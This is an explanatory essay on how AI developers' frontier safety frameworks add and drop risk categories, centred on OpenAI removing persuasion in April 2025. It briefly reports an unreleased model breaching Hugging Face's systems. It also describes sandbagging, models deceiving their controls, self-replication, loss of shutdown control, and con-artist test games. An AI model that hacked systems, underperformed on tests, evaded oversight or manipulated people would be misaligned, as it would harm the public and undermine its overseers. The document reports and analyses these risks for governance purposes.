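# When low measured risk justifies dropping an AI risk category

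## What a tracked risk category is, and how OpenAI removed persuasion

A frontier safety framework is a published document that explains which severe risks an AI developer tests its most capable models for, and what the developer does when a model reaches a stated limit. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, Meta has a Frontier AI Framework, and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. These documents began as voluntary commitments, and developers revise them fairly often.

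Each framework centers on a list of risks. It requires the developer to test for each listed risk before release and to add safeguards if the tests show serious risk. It requires nothing for other risks, though the developer may still choose to do a good deal about them. Developers occasionally remove a risk from the list.

The best-known case is persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for example in an election. OpenAI added persuasion to its list in December 2023 and removed it in April 2025. In May 2026 the risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anyone who keeps such a list will eventually have to decide how weak the test results for a risk must be, and how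 good the tests, before it is reasonable to stop tracking it.

### What tracking obliges a developer to do

OpenAI calls the risks listed in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked categories. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The procedure is the same for each and is easiest to follow for biology.

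OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, reviews and approves each threat model. OpenAI then writes capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to materially increase the risk. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold when it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) make a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or when it could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human if connected to laboratory equipment.

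The next step is capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what harm it has caused. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model and compares the scores with levels it set beforehand. If doubt remains, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a slower study, such as a laboratory trial by an outside party. OpenAI also commits to serious elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the score as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world.

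A model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each tracked category, and its reasons for deploying.

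Obligations differ even among the tracked categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary on version 2, identifies cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A High rating in self-improvement triggers only security controls.

Cybersecurity is also where the procedure has had the most visible effect. In *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold and therefore required stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had given the preliminary evidence about Astra as one reason for tightening its monitoring and containment. The same post also cited an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI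 model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI had by then paused two weeks of training meant for deployment and was holding back its largest planned run. Because of the breach, these pauses can't be credited to the threshold alone, but the threshold did give OpenAI a defined line, and the company announced publicly when a model crossed it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. She also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the list of April 2025 may change again.

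When a developer removes a category, this procedure no longer applies to that risk. There is no threshold for a model to cross, so no test result can hold up a release. The developer no longer has to run the tests, and outsiders lose the series of published results that let them compare one model with the next. The developer can still do research, ban certain uses and police misuse, but at its own discretion or under other documents with other rules.

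### How a list gets shorter, and on what grounds

Strictly, removing a risk category means taking it off the list altogether. A developer can also downgrade a risk to a weaker status, which in OpenAI's framework is the research category. The company keeps developing threat models and better measurements for risks in this category and shares summaries of its findings "where feasible", but it does not have to test for them at each release. Public bodies downgrade risks too. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that some members of the European Parliament worried that a draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act had turned mandatory testing for disinformation and threats to democracy into a voluntary consideration.

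Merging and narrowing are harder to spot because the list's headings may hardly change. Merging folds one risk into another, so tests for one can end up standing for both. In its combined biological and chemical category, OpenAI promises safeguards against both kinds of threat, but it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as the indicator for the whole category. Narrowing keeps the heading but reduces what it covers or how many models are tested. For example, Goldman and Kahn reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that version 2 no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use).

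Developers also drop risk categories for different reasons, and some reasons stay valid longer than others. A developer may say its tests show that models cannot yet do the dangerous thing, but the next model may score higher. It may argue that the harm would not be severe enough to belong on the list. Better models would not change that argument, though a different view of the harm would. It may admit that nobody has a workable test, which holds until somebody builds one. Or it may prefer to handle the risk through other means, such as terms of service or legislation, in which case much depends on whether those work. Political pressure and money can also lead developers to drop a category, though they seldom give those as reasons.

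Outside observers offered several of these reasons within a day of the persuasion decision. An anonymous AI safety researcher with no tie to OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack, and that terms of service seemed a reasonable way to deal with it. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Neither suggested that the models were bad at persuading people, and Etzioni thought the decision was a mistake because the models were getting better at it.

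### Persuasion on the list, from 2023 to early 2025

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its framework, marked "Beta", on 18 December 2023. Its four tracked categories were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI described the set as an effort to find the smallest number of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. The persuasion category also included tests for deception and social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving up money, access or information.

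The persuasion scale compares a model with human persuaders. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare among people because it takes a lot of effort, whereas a model can produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost no effort. A model that is only as persuasive as an ordinary writer could therefore matter a great deal.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the line |
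|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Match typical human-written content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Significant help to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams, much like hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
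| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

At Medium, a model is about as persuasive as an average op-ed, and at High it is as persuasive as somebody who can sway a whole country. The gap is so large that a model could improve a lot and stay at Medium. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and left the details of measurement for later, so it is hard to picture an experiment that would have put a model at High.

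OpenAI published its ratings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Four of them span the period: the *GPT-4o System Card*, the card for the reasoning model o1, the *Deep research System Card* (for an agent that browses the web and writes reports), and the GPT-4.5 card (OpenAI, 2025).

| Model, date of card | Persuasion | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
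| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Medium (borderline) | Low | Low | Low |
| o1, December 2024 (o1-preview and o1-mini had the same ratings) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Deep research, 25 February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

Persuasion was the first category rated above Low in these cards, and in August 2024 it was the only one. A model's overall rating was the highest of its category ratings, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a Medium-risk model.

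OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's text by comparing its articles and chatbots with articles by professional human writers on selected political topics, and measuring the effect on participants' opinions. Overall the AI material was no more persuasive than the human material, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve instances, which put the model marginally into Medium under thresholds registered in advance. GPT-4o's voice scored Low. To test it, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races about hypothetical party preferences. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of a human recording, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of talking to another person. A week later the effect was 0.8% for the conversations and −0.72% for the clips, both close to zero.

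By February 2025 OpenAI was using different tests. It tested deep research with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters graded how persuasive replies by people and by models were, with 3,000 gradings in all. All the models OpenAI tested scored in roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies. OpenAI would have described performance above the 95th percentile as far better than humans. The other two tests were games between models. In MakeMePay, a model playing a con artist tries to get money out of GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just been given $100. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword without GPT-4o noticing the attempt.

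OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, against 36% for deep research, partly by asking for only two or three dollars at a time, though deep research took more money in total. GPT-4.5 also won the codeword game 72% of the time, against 24% for deep research. OpenAI called this performance "state-of-the-art". The games were played against another language model, GPT-4o, and fooling it is quite different from swaying a voter, so the scores are weak evidence about elections in either direction. But they are no evidence that the capability was fading.

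In both February cards, OpenAI also wrote that it was "reconsidering" its approach. It said that real persuasion risk depends not only on the ability to write persuasive text but also on how someone personalises the content, distributes it at scale and presents it over time. The influence operations it had caught on its own platform, it wrote, often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. OpenAI had already warned in the o1 card that weeks or months of contact with a model might have effects that the tests missed. These statements read as a complaint that the tests were too narrow, which would be a reason to broaden them. Instead, OpenAI took the category off the list 47 days after the GPT-4.5 card.

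### The removal of April 2025

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI covers persuasion in one paragraph and part of a change-log entry. It says that it prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, continues to study how persuasive its models are, and investigates misuse, including influence operations. It adds that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that it contributes to these through C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for tracing where digital content came from, and by supporting state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. OpenAI leaves persuasion out because the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and, in its view, persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

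The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), listed three measures that would address persuasion instead: the Model Spec, which is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and continuing investigations into misuse. Goldman and Kahn explained that, in practice, OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before releasing them and would watch for violations afterwards.

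OpenAI does not say which of its criteria persuasion fails. The criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Severity seems most likely, since the same sentence of OpenAI's explanation refers to the definition of severe harm, which is measured in deaths, injuries and dollars. The 2023 levels described effects on elections, state secrets and the control of nations, and it is not obvious how to put a dollar figure on a swung election. But the February cards would support a different answer, that OpenAI no longer trusted its way of measuring the risk, and OpenAI's explanation leaves both possible.

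OpenAI also never claims that persuasion risk is low. The closest statement in version 2 is that the limitations of OpenAI's models had so far made them safe to deploy in every area the framework tracked. That applies equally to biology and cybersecurity, which both stayed on the list. Persuasion is the standard example of a dropped risk category, but OpenAI did not give low test results as its reason for dropping it. The case is therefore not a precedent for dropping a category on those grounds.

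Version 2 also removed the Medium level, where persuasion had always been rated. OpenAI said it deleted the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is hard to reconcile with the o1 card, in which OpenAI wrote that it had enhanced its monitoring for CBRN and persuasion "given their Medium designation", and reported a new refusal behaviour for political persuasion tasks. A Medium rating could not block a release, but it seems to have led to some additional safety work.

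In version 2, OpenAI also dropped the requirement to present evidence against a proposed change to the framework, though the Safety Advisory Group still reviews such changes. Under the Beta, a team proposing a change had to send the group a written case summarizing the evidence for it "(and evidence against)". OpenAI did not promise to publish these cases, and in version 2 it does not mention whether anyone wrote one for persuasion.

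### What happened to nuclear risk and model autonomy

OpenAI changed two other categories in the same revision, and it explained both changes more fully.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk out of CBRN and made it a research category. It reasoned that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is largely classified, that the physical barriers are high (especially obtaining fissile material), and that a developer cannot fully study the problem outside a classified setting. This is consistent with the deep research card, where OpenAI had concluded from unclassified information that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It added that the conclusion was limited by what it could test, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the US Department of Energy. OpenAI therefore kept this risk in the framework despite a low result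 from a partial test, but removed persuasion, which had a Medium rating and some record scores.

OpenAI split model autonomy into three categories. AI self-improvement became a tracked category because it could bring a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities and because OpenAI had separate evaluations for it. Two others became research categories: long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of a model to survive, copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI wrote that the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough for tracking but could qualify later. For replication, its table lists conversion to a tracked category as a possible next step.

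OpenAI did not make persuasion a research category, and the criteria alone cannot explain why. It defines a research category as an area that fails the tests for tracking but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm", and on which the company is working now. By its own account, OpenAI was still studying persuasion. Perhaps it had concluded that persuasion could not even contribute to severe harm as it defines the term, which would be a strong claim about a risk whose top level it had described sixteen months before as a weapon for controlling nation-states. Or perhaps it still took the risk seriously and wanted other teams to manage it under other rules, which fits better with the remark about systemic and societal solutions. Either way, persuasion did not get the commitment to develop a threat model and measurements that comes with research status, or the periodic review in which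 the Safety Advisory Group considers whether the evidence calls for a change.

Parts of the old persuasion category survive in other categories. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering where an attack needs it, and the research category called undermining safeguards includes deception by a model working against its controls. Both concern a model that deceives people or its overseers while doing something else, so neither covers a campaign that uses a model to change the minds of a million voters.

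## The case for removing a category that fails written criteria

OpenAI defended removing persuasion in a single paragraph, but a better defence starts from the criteria it published in the same document for deciding which risks belong on the list. If persuasion fails those criteria, OpenAI had grounds to drop it whatever the test scores were. Much of the argument is about protecting the remaining tests, so people who worry about AI risk have reason to take it seriously.

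### Why a short list can be safer

Each tracked category adds testing to every release, and developers have little time for it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever. In the version log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that during the policy's first year it finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anyone who thinks biology is the deadlier risk would still rather see those tests done properly than see another category added.

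When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it wrote that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) starts from a few catastrophic outcomes so that the company can concentrate on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons, rather than on a wide range of theoretical risks that its technology may not plausibly present. A list that only grows also becomes less useful, because staff and outsiders can't tell from it which risks should alarm them. Meta wrote that it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria.

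Scarce attention doesn't fully explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion. OpenAI had four tracked categories in 2023. In 2025 it had three, plus five research categories, including sandbagging, which means a model performing differently in tests than it would in real use. Limited resources could explain why persuasion is no longer a tracked category, but they are a poor explanation for why it didn't become a research category, which requires less work.

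Tracking also does little when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Persuasion's High threshold, a "country-wide change agent", was too vague to settle that. Even in biology, Anthropic found its pre-set levels far more ambiguous than it had expected, and could not be sure whether some models that had clearly approached a threshold had passed it. With a threshold as vague as persuasion's, a developer can test each model, publish a Medium rating and release the model anyway, while the public takes the category as a sign of protection. This argument is weaker against the Medium rating, which did lead to some extra monitoring.

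Another argument for removing a category is that not every harm needs a test before release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues score twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They note that those industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, an approach that doesn't work for irreversible or global harm. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives similar reasons for singling out some risks, including that their impacts could be instantaneous or irreversible. By this reasoning, a developer should focus its limited pre-release effort on harms it could not correct later, and handle the rest by monitoring and correcting them after release.

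Published criteria also make it harder for a developer to drop an inconvenient risk and offer whatever reason sounds best, because outsiders can check the reason against the criteria. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. OpenAI at least published both its criteria and a change log. But a developer can also rewrite its criteria. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, even though readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself. OpenAI also kept some discretion. It chooses categories through a "holistic" assessment, and when it finds a real risk of severe harm, it "may" decide to track it.

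### The five criteria and where they come from

OpenAI treats a capability as a tracked category if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. It says in a footnote that these criteria were partly informed by Meta's framework, which is dated 3 February 2025, about ten weeks earlier. Four of the five have a counterpart in Meta's framework, three of them under the same name.

| Criterion | OpenAI's definition, April 2025 | Meta's counterpart, February 2025 |
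|---|---|---|
| Plausible | One can identify a causal pathway to a severe harm that frontier AI enables | The same, plus at least one threat scenario on that pathway that Meta can simulate |
| Measurable | OpenAI can construct or adopt capability evaluations that closely track the potential for the severe harm | No separate criterion |
| Severe | A plausible threat model reaches OpenAI's bar for severe harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | "Catastrophic": large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, with no figures |
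| Net new | Nobody can currently bring about the outcome, at that scale, through that actor or at that cost, with existing tools (such as those of 2021) and without frontier AI | The same, without the example year or the words about frontier AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Almost the same words |

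OpenAI's change to "net new" closes a loophole. Under Meta's 2025 wording, "existing tools" could include a rival's AI model, so once one company had released a dangerous model, the risk would no longer be new for any other company, and all of them could drop it from their lists. OpenAI prevents this by comparing with a world without frontier AI. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the undated second version of its document, does much the same by comparing with tools that don't include general-purpose AI.

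The severity figures are OpenAI's own, and they matter a lot. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk for regulatory compliance, given in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes more than 50 deaths from a single incident or a billion dollars in financial damage. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost 20 billion dollars would be 20 times Anthropic's dollar figure but at most a tenth of OpenAI's. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. That's a reasonable aim, but a risk can fall below this bar and still be enormous by ordinary standards.

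### Persuasion, nuclear risk and self-improvement against the criteria

OpenAI doesn't publish a criterion-by-criterion assessment of any category, so the verdicts below are inferences from its definitions and what it says about each risk.

| Criterion | Persuasion | Nuclear and radiological | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably passes, if a severe harm lies at the end of the pathway | Doubtful, given the physical barriers | Passes, according to OpenAI |
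| Measurable | Open: tests exist, but OpenAI doubted that they captured the real-world risk | Fails outside a classified setting | Passes: OpenAI has separate evaluations |
| Severe | Open for elections, stronger for fraud | Nuclear passes easily, radiological is open | Open: the harm is indirect |
| Net new | Passes if lower cost counts, as the definition allows | Probably passes for groups without a state behind them | Passes, according to OpenAI |
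| Instantaneous or irremediable | Open | Nuclear passes | Passes as "potentially irremediable" |

Persuasion doesn't clearly fail any of the criteria, which is a problem for the view that they settled the matter. The criterion it is most likely to fail is severity. But a category needs only one plausible threat model that meets the bar, and elections aren't the only candidate. OpenAI's own 2023 framework described scams as a use of a persuasive model. Losses from large-scale fraud can be measured in dollars, which avoids the difficulty of valuing an election.

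Meta has since added fraud to its list. The second version of its framework includes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from scaled long-form fraud, extortion and scams. It describes a model that automates choosing victims, writing messages, inventing a persona and grooming. The entry comes under cybersecurity, and its example capabilities are mostly about moving money and running fake accounts. Meta gives no dollar figure, so the fraud scenario might still fall below OpenAI's threshold. Even so, Meta applied nearly the same criteria as OpenAI and found that part of the old persuasion category belonged on its list.

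The criteria apply most clearly to nuclear risk. OpenAI's point about classified information closely matches the "measurable" condition, and its point about physical barriers also counts against plausibility. Radiological weapons are harder to judge. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe and gives them priority, but it doesn't say whether a radiological attack would be severe enough by itself to meet the criteria.

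AI self-improvement's place on the list depends more on judgement than any other category's. OpenAI calls the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, but gives little detail about the severe harm. At the High threshold, the only harm it describes is that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". At Critical, new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than OpenAI's oversight can handle. Any deaths or financial losses would come later, through some other capability. Self-improvement would fit fairly well under one of OpenAI's descriptions of a research category, which covers capabilities that cause no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against other risks.

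If an indirect route to severe harm is enough for self-improvement, a defender of the removal has to explain why it isn't enough for persuasion, which could sway an election and so lead to government decisions that cause deaths or losses. A decent answer is that runaway acceleration could leave a developer with no time to react, whereas millions of voters, rival campaigns, courts or newspapers might stop a persuasion campaign. That answer depends on a judgement about how well those institutions work, which the five criteria don't provide.

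### A risk that nobody can measure

OpenAI added "measurable" as a separate condition. Meta had already partly covered the idea by asking for threat scenarios it could simulate. OpenAI goes further by requiring evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm. A risk that meets the other four criteria can still lose its tracked status because no adequate test exists.

The case for requiring a category to be measurable is that a test that doesn't track the harm can hold up a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. The second error also comes with a published score that gives false reassurance. However, a risk doesn't get smaller when nobody can measure it. Nuclear risk, for example, fails on measurement but is about as severe as a risk can get. The rule also depends on the developer's own effort. OpenAI writes that it "can construct or adopt" evaluations, so the lack of a test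 today shouldn't be enough to fail a category. But OpenAI decides what it can construct, and if a company never invests in a hard test, the category will keep failing.

Measurement can also fail because models get better. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A developer applying the "measurable" condition literally could drop biology at that point, just as the models were becoming more dangerous. Nobody has proposed this, and Anthropic instead put safeguards in place as a precaution while the question stayed open. This suggests that a developer could use measurability to decide whether to start tracking a new risk, but not treat a later loss of measurability as a reason to stop.

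Meta found another way around the problem when it added loss of control as a risk category, defined as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Because it considered many of the eventual harms and their timing unforeseeable, it looks for observable failures in its ability to evaluate a system before deployment and to monitor it in operation. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if control failed. It lists other loss-of-control threats, which it can't yet assess rigorously, for further research. A developer could try something similar for persuasion by testing for an intermediate failure, such as a model's ability to run thousands of convincing fake accounts, without having to predict an election result.

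### Whether slow harms can ever qualify

The fifth criterion can include slow harms, although it appears to exclude them. Because it contains an "or", a harm that builds up over years still qualifies if nobody can feasibly undo it. OpenAI's list includes a gradual example, since one of its indicators for Critical self-improvement is a faster rate of progress sustained for several months. Meta seems to read its own version as excluding all slow harms. In the second version of its framework, Meta says that some catastrophic harms may fail the criteria because they unfold gradually or are partially remediable, and that it addresses these serious harms through other safety and integrity processes.

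For persuasion, then, a lot depends on whether people can reverse the damage. Voters can correct a bad result at the next election, unless the winner has changed the rules. Restoring trust may be much harder once people no longer believe any news source. OpenAI takes no position on whether either harm is reversible.

The wording also works poorly for diffuse harm, which consists of many small effects spread over many people or a long time. Both companies ask what happens once the outcome has occurred, but a diffuse harm doesn't occur at a single moment. A reviewer who checks each year will probably conclude that people could still repair the damage, and may keep concluding this after it is no longer true.

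Research status only partly addresses this. OpenAI could add a slow harm to its research categories, since its general definition doesn't rule that out. But when OpenAI explains the definition, it describes capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and capabilities that pose no direct risk but could weaken safeguards. A slow, direct and measurable harm fits neither description, and none of the five research categories is a slow harm to society. Research status is also partly a step toward tracking, but more research can only produce a better test, which wouldn't make a gradual harm sudden. A risk that fails on speed alone could become a tracked category only if someone showed that the harm is irreversible.

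### Anthropic's narrower weapons thresholds

Anthropic has also narrowed a category, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to chemical and biological weapons, and didn't explain the change in the obvious places. Version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025, had thresholds for all four kinds of weapon and for autonomous AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the research centre GovAI of the February 2026 version, describes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage and automated research. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic assesses the model against CB-1, which concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026), which lists the areas evaluated under the policy,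 also refers only to chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic did not explain why it dropped the radiological and nuclear part of its weapons heading in any of the three places where a reader might expect a reason. In the announcement of version 3.0, it discusses ambiguous thresholds, slow government action and safeguards that no company could provide alone. In the version log, it calls the new policy a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. In the Mythos Preview card, it describes the move from the old policy to the new one and calls the changes in how it discusses evaluations "relatively subtle". Anthropic may have reasoned as OpenAI did about classified information and physical barriers, but that is a guess. The narrower thresholds also don't show that it stopped all other work on nuclear risk.

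Anthropic handled a change to the wording of CB-2 differently. In the Mythos Preview card, it admitted that on a very literal reading its model, and many others, already gave "significant help" to the relevant threat actors. It argued that this reading missed the danger it had in mind, a major step change like constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text. It did so in version 3.3, in May 2026, and published a marked-up comparison with the previous version. The later Claude Mythos 5.1 card describes CB-2 as the point at which a model functionally replaces rare expert talent.

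Sceptics will say that Anthropic changed the threshold after its models had reached it. That may be a fair complaint, and outsiders can make it because Anthropic published the old text, the new text and its reason for the change. On radiological and nuclear weapons, these documents give no reason that an outsider could examine. OpenAI briefly explains the obstacles and whom it will consult on the same risks, and an expert could dispute each point.

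## The case for keeping a category while its risk is uncertain

Even a developer that explains a removal well loses the ability to notice when the risk starts to grow, which it can only do if it is already testing. Developers test to catch this growth, so a tracked category should score low for most of the time they track it. A low score means that the danger hasn't arrived yet, so it isn't a good reason to stop testing.

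### Low scores and early warning

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings show how quickly a low score can go out of date. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Low in February 2025, and Astra reached Critical eighteen months later. OpenAI reworded the thresholds in between, but in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the cybersecurity ones "essentially unchanged". If OpenAI had dropped the categories where GPT-4.5 scored lowest, cybersecurity and model autonomy would have gone before persuasion.

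Persuasion risk might not have risen the same way, because people may be hard to persuade beyond a certain point, however good the arguments, while computer systems have no such resistance. But in early 2025 nobody knew which of the four categories would rise fastest, and OpenAI could only find out by testing all of them.

Scores can also jump between one test and the next. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds slightly below its capability thresholds, to flag that a model might cross a capability threshold before the next scheduled assessment. DeepMind's cybersecurity results show why it wants that margin. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges in its test, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. DeepMind had expected the test to become too easy and had built 13 harder challenges.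 Gemini 3 Pro couldn't complete any of them from start to finish, so DeepMind could still tell that the model was short of the threshold. If DeepMind had stopped testing after the 2.5 models, it would have had neither the new score nor the harder test.

A developer that drops a category also stops adding to its record of past scores. DeepMind had manipulation results for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so it could compare them. The newer model showed no statistically significant improvement at manipulation. It used manipulative tactics more often, whether or not it was told to, but this didn't seem to make it more effective. A company that had stopped testing could easily miss a change like that. If it started testing again later, it would have to run its old models through the new test to see a trend.

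A company that drops a category may also lose the skills to study it. For the Gemini 3 Pro study, DeepMind recruited 610 participants and got approval from an ethics committee staffed by outside academics. People who know how to run such studies may move to other work if nobody needs the results. OpenAI may well have kept such people, since it planned to go on studying persuasion.

Outsiders probably lose the most when a developer drops a category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's promise to publish evaluation results mentions only tracked categories. OpenAI could therefore keep testing persuasion privately, while voters, researchers and regulators would learn only what it chose to tell them.

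### The objections of April 2025

Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI removing persuasion from its framework and to the reason it gave, though he hadn't thought the current risk was high. On a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical), he had scored an earlier model, GPT-4-Turbo, at about 1.5 for persuasion, the lowest of his five scores. He agreed that OpenAI could handle Medium-level persuasion outside the framework, and he accepted the downgrading of nuclear and radiological risk because "prioritization is important". His objection was about the higher levels of persuasion risk, and he wrote that "you need to be tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems".

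Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that society has a role in addressing persuasion, but argued that even a prepared society couldn't cope with a model at the old Critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. The only criterion he found that persuasion might fail was the rule that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought the rule made sense for harms that people can notice and correct. Persuasion could be different, because the people who would have to correct the harm would be the ones the model had persuaded, and a persuasive enough model could even convince its users that it wasn't especially persuasive.

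This goes beyond whether voters can reverse a bad election result, because it suggests the harm could make people less willing to reverse anything. But Mowshowitz gave no example of this happening, and friends, newspapers and other chatbots also influence what a real chatbot's users believe. The argument is strongest at the top of the old scale, and OpenAI never rated a model above Medium. Mowshowitz thinks the problem starts well below Critical, which would be a reason to begin testing early, while people can still trust their own judgement of the results.

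Some of the experts Goldman and Kahn quoted in Fortune, including Etzioni, also objected to the removal itself. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution who works on AI ethics, said that OpenAI had ignored context and that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. If she is right, an average result for a whole population isn't enough to justify the removal, because a model could have little effect on most people and a large one on a vulnerable minority.

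Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, was more concerned about the pattern. She said it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave a risk lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be "inching up" on it. The timing fits her description, given GPT-4.5's results in the persuasion games two months earlier, though one could share her worry and still think persuasion belongs somewhere else.

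Not every critic quoted in the article wanted persuasion back. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, objected to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe did not condemn the change to persuasion and said its effect on politics remained to be seen.

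Two commentators accepted the removal, but neither relied on OpenAI's point about severe harm. The anonymous safety researcher pointed to the difficulty of testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says dropping the category "seems right to me", though its author remains "somewhat worried" about manipulation and deception and less worried about models changing people's views. DeepMind made a similar distinction five months later.

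### DeepMind's harmful manipulation threshold

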